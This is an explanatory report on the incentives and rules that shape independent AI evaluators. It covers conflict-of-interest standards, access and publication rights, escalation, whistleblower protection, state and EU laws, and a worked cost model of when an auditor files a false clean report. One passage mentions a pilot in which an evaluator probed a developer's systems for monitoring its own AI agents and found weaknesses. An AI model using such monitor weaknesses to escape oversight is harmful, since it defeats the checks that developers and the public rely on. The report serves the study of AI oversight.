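Conflict-of-interest rules mainly reduce B, the side benefits that an auditor could lose by reporting bad news. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, last updated in December 2025, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. People should not take part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being evaluated.

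The ban on shareholders removes a shared incentive completely. Disclosure does not, and in the coin-jar experiment it made advisers exaggerate more.

Bak-Coleman lists five gaps in AEF-1:

- It asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor now, and misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.
- It requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor.
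- It is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues.
- It cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Other fields already have solutions to the first two. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and under a similar rule METR's checklist would have covered Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator could do the same for staff with ties to a rival developer.

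Friendships and future access are much harder to write rules about. A form cannot remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back, but guaranteed access would, because the developer could no longer withhold an invitation. Bak-Coleman published his list on 3 December 2026, and the forum does not seem to have replied publicly in the following days.

Business ties between evaluators and AI companies need a separate rule. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling some services to their clients. Read narrowly, this rule would not cover Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, because that business sells to other companies, but the broader ban in the forum's open letter on embedded evaluators would.

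Rules that protect trade secrets can weaken an auditor's incentive to report honestly. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers and evaluators have discussed preventing staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the restriction applied to a whole organisation, a small evaluator would depend on a single developer for its access, and V would account for most of what the evaluator had to lose.

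### Access, escalation and the right to publish

Much of an evaluator's dependence on a developer comes from permissions the developer can withdraw. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend settling access, independence, secrecy and legal protection before an assessment begins. An embedded evaluator should see what an employee doing similar risk assessments or a senior alignment researcher would see. A developer that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason.

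One proposal is for assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. It is based partly on a pilot in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Continuous access reduces honest error, but it makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer only if the developer cannot end that access after a bad report.

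If a developer refused to share evidence, Kalkar and colleagues would send the dispute to a neutral arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. If the evidence still did not arrive, the auditor could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the developer could not get a pass by withholding records. This would work only if customers and regulators treated "insufficient evidence" as a bad result.

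Publication needs similar protection. Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer remove narrowly defined sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether a removal affects the conclusions. However, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had promised evaluators independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of full reports.

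Under Anthropic's distinction, the organisations with the least reputation to lose get the weakest rights, and they are also the most likely to need the work. A right of approval lets a developer block a report without offering the evaluator anything, so even an evaluator that meets the honesty condition may be unable to tell the public what it found.

Escalation rules determine who else hears of a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee responsible for responding to it, and send unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would publish which recommendations it intends to follow. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to the government as a last resort. This last step matters most for honesty, because a company could no longer bury a finding just by persuading its own people.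 A duty to escalate also gives an evaluator less room to dismiss an awkward finding as too minor to mention.

An evaluator may also stay quiet because it fears that the developer will sue over a critical report. Avoiding that expense has the same effect as a side benefit from giving a clean report. Legal protection for evaluators who follow the agreed terms would lower B at little public cost, as long as it excluded those who conceal their findings.

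Readers also need to know how much an audit could have established. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that would help show this. They recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. Labeling an audit with its level would make it harder for a developer to present a brief test of one model as approval of the whole company, though it would not make the auditor more honest.

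### Protecting people who report misconduct

Hiding a finding usually requires several people to stay silent. Suppose five employees of an audit firm know that a manager deleted a serious result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 23%. Doubling each person's chance to 10% raises it to 41%, above the 30% needed to keep the firm in the earlier example honest. In practice the five may all fear the same manager, which would make their decisions less independent and the real figure lower.

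Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Developers' employees need protection too. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A channel that makes employees go to the company first will not reassure them.

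A government can also pay for honest reports. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people who give the American financial regulator original information that leads to penalties of more than $1m can receive between 10% and 30% of what it collects. A comparable programme for AI would need enforceable penalties to fund the rewards, and the voluntary White House accord has none. Rewards also encourage some people to exaggerate, though less so if the regulator pays only after confirming the facts.

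Whistleblowers can expose a deleted result or an invented test because they know that something improper has happened. They are of little use against unconscious leniency, since everyone involved may think the report is fair.

### What the laws require

So far, legislators have done more to create a profession of AI auditors than to change who hires them. The table uses Kalkar and colleagues for the American measures as of October 2026, and Charnock and colleagues for the wording of the Illinois law and the European code.

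| Measure | Status | Requirement | Who chooses the auditor | Who supervises the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | The developer | No body named |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None for developers; IVOs can seek official status | Developers that want verification | Government Operations Agency |
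| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | Not specified | Government Operations Agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None; a pilot with up to five IVOs | Companies that want verification | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments of very large developers every six months | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Department of Commerce |
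| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that sign it | Qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models | The company | Rules on qualifications still under discussion in June 2026 |

Sources disagree about whether SB 813 became law and what it contained. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, and describes a version with a liability shield and a role for the state's attorney general. Kalkar and colleagues, writing later, list it as enacted, name a different agency, and don't mention a liability shield. AI Frontiers may have been describing an earlier version.

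Illinois has the strongest American law passed so far, because it makes audits compulsory. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law does not specify who decides which auditors qualify. If financial independence rules out only shares and loans, an auditor can still depend on the developer for next year's fee. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, one of which is a safety framework that the developer writes. An honest clean report might therefore be little evidence that the framework is any good.

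The FRONTIER Act would add licensing and reports to federal overseers, which should raise L and q if the overseers read the reports and act on them. According to AI Frontiers, developers would still typically select and pay their verifiers under this kind of law.

The European code requires companies to ensure that their outside evaluators are independent and adequately qualified. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) still invited experts to a workshop on what those words should mean in practice. Until the Commission settles that, each company has considerable freedom to decide who counts as independent.

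Laws also determine the consequences of an unfavourable report. Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people or do $1bn of damage. A truthful report of a less serious risk might then have as little effect as a truthful report on a Gujarat factory slightly over the pollution limit. Just above the threshold, an evaluator's judgement could decide whether the developer may release its model, so the developer would have much to gain from influencing that judgement.

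### One audit under three arrangements

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious fault in a developer's model and is deciding whether to report it. All figures here are invented. The developer's future business is worth $3m to the evaluator, and a clean report raises the chance of keeping it from 40% to 90%. Other benefits of staying on good terms, such as consulting and jobs, are worth $0.6m. The evaluator would give up $0.2m to avoid filing a false report. Being caught filing one would cost it $5m, and without backchecks the chance of being caught is 5%.

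In the third arrangement, an independent team rechecks one audit in five and has a 60% chance of finding the hidden fault when it does. This brings the total chance of exposure to 16.4%.

| | Developer chooses and pays | Pooled fund | Pooled fund with backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in future work (ΔV) | $1.5m | $0 | $0 |
| Side benefits (B) | $0.6m | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Total gain from lying | $2.1m | $0.6m | $0.6m |
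| Expected loss from exposure (qL) | $0.25m | $0.25m | $0.82m |
| Scruples (c) | $0.2m | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Total cost of lying | $0.45m | $0.45m | $1.02m |
| More profitable choice | False clean report | False clean report | Honest report |

The pooled fund removes most of the gain from lying, but not quite enough to make honesty the better choice. Adding backchecks is enough, even if the evaluator resents them so much that it loses all its scruples. Backchecks without the fund would fail, because the evaluator would gain $2.1m from a lie that cost it $1.02m. For them to work alone, the chance of exposure would have to reach 38%.

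If the evaluator leaves the fault out of an otherwise accurate report and the backcheck has only a 10% chance of noticing, the total chance of exposure is about 7%. The cost of lying then falls to about $0.55m, slightly less than the gain. Conflict rules that halved the side benefits would make honesty the better choice again, even if the pooled fund were the only other rule in place.

None of these arrangements would stop a developer with enough at stake from bribing the evaluator. If reporting the fault would delay a release and cost the developer $40m, it could easily offer the evaluator more than the $0.42m advantage that honest reporting has in the last column. With a 16.4% chance of exposure, a developer that cared only about money would suppress the finding unless the penalty exceeded roughly $240m. The developer would have to bear that penalty, since few evaluators could pay it.
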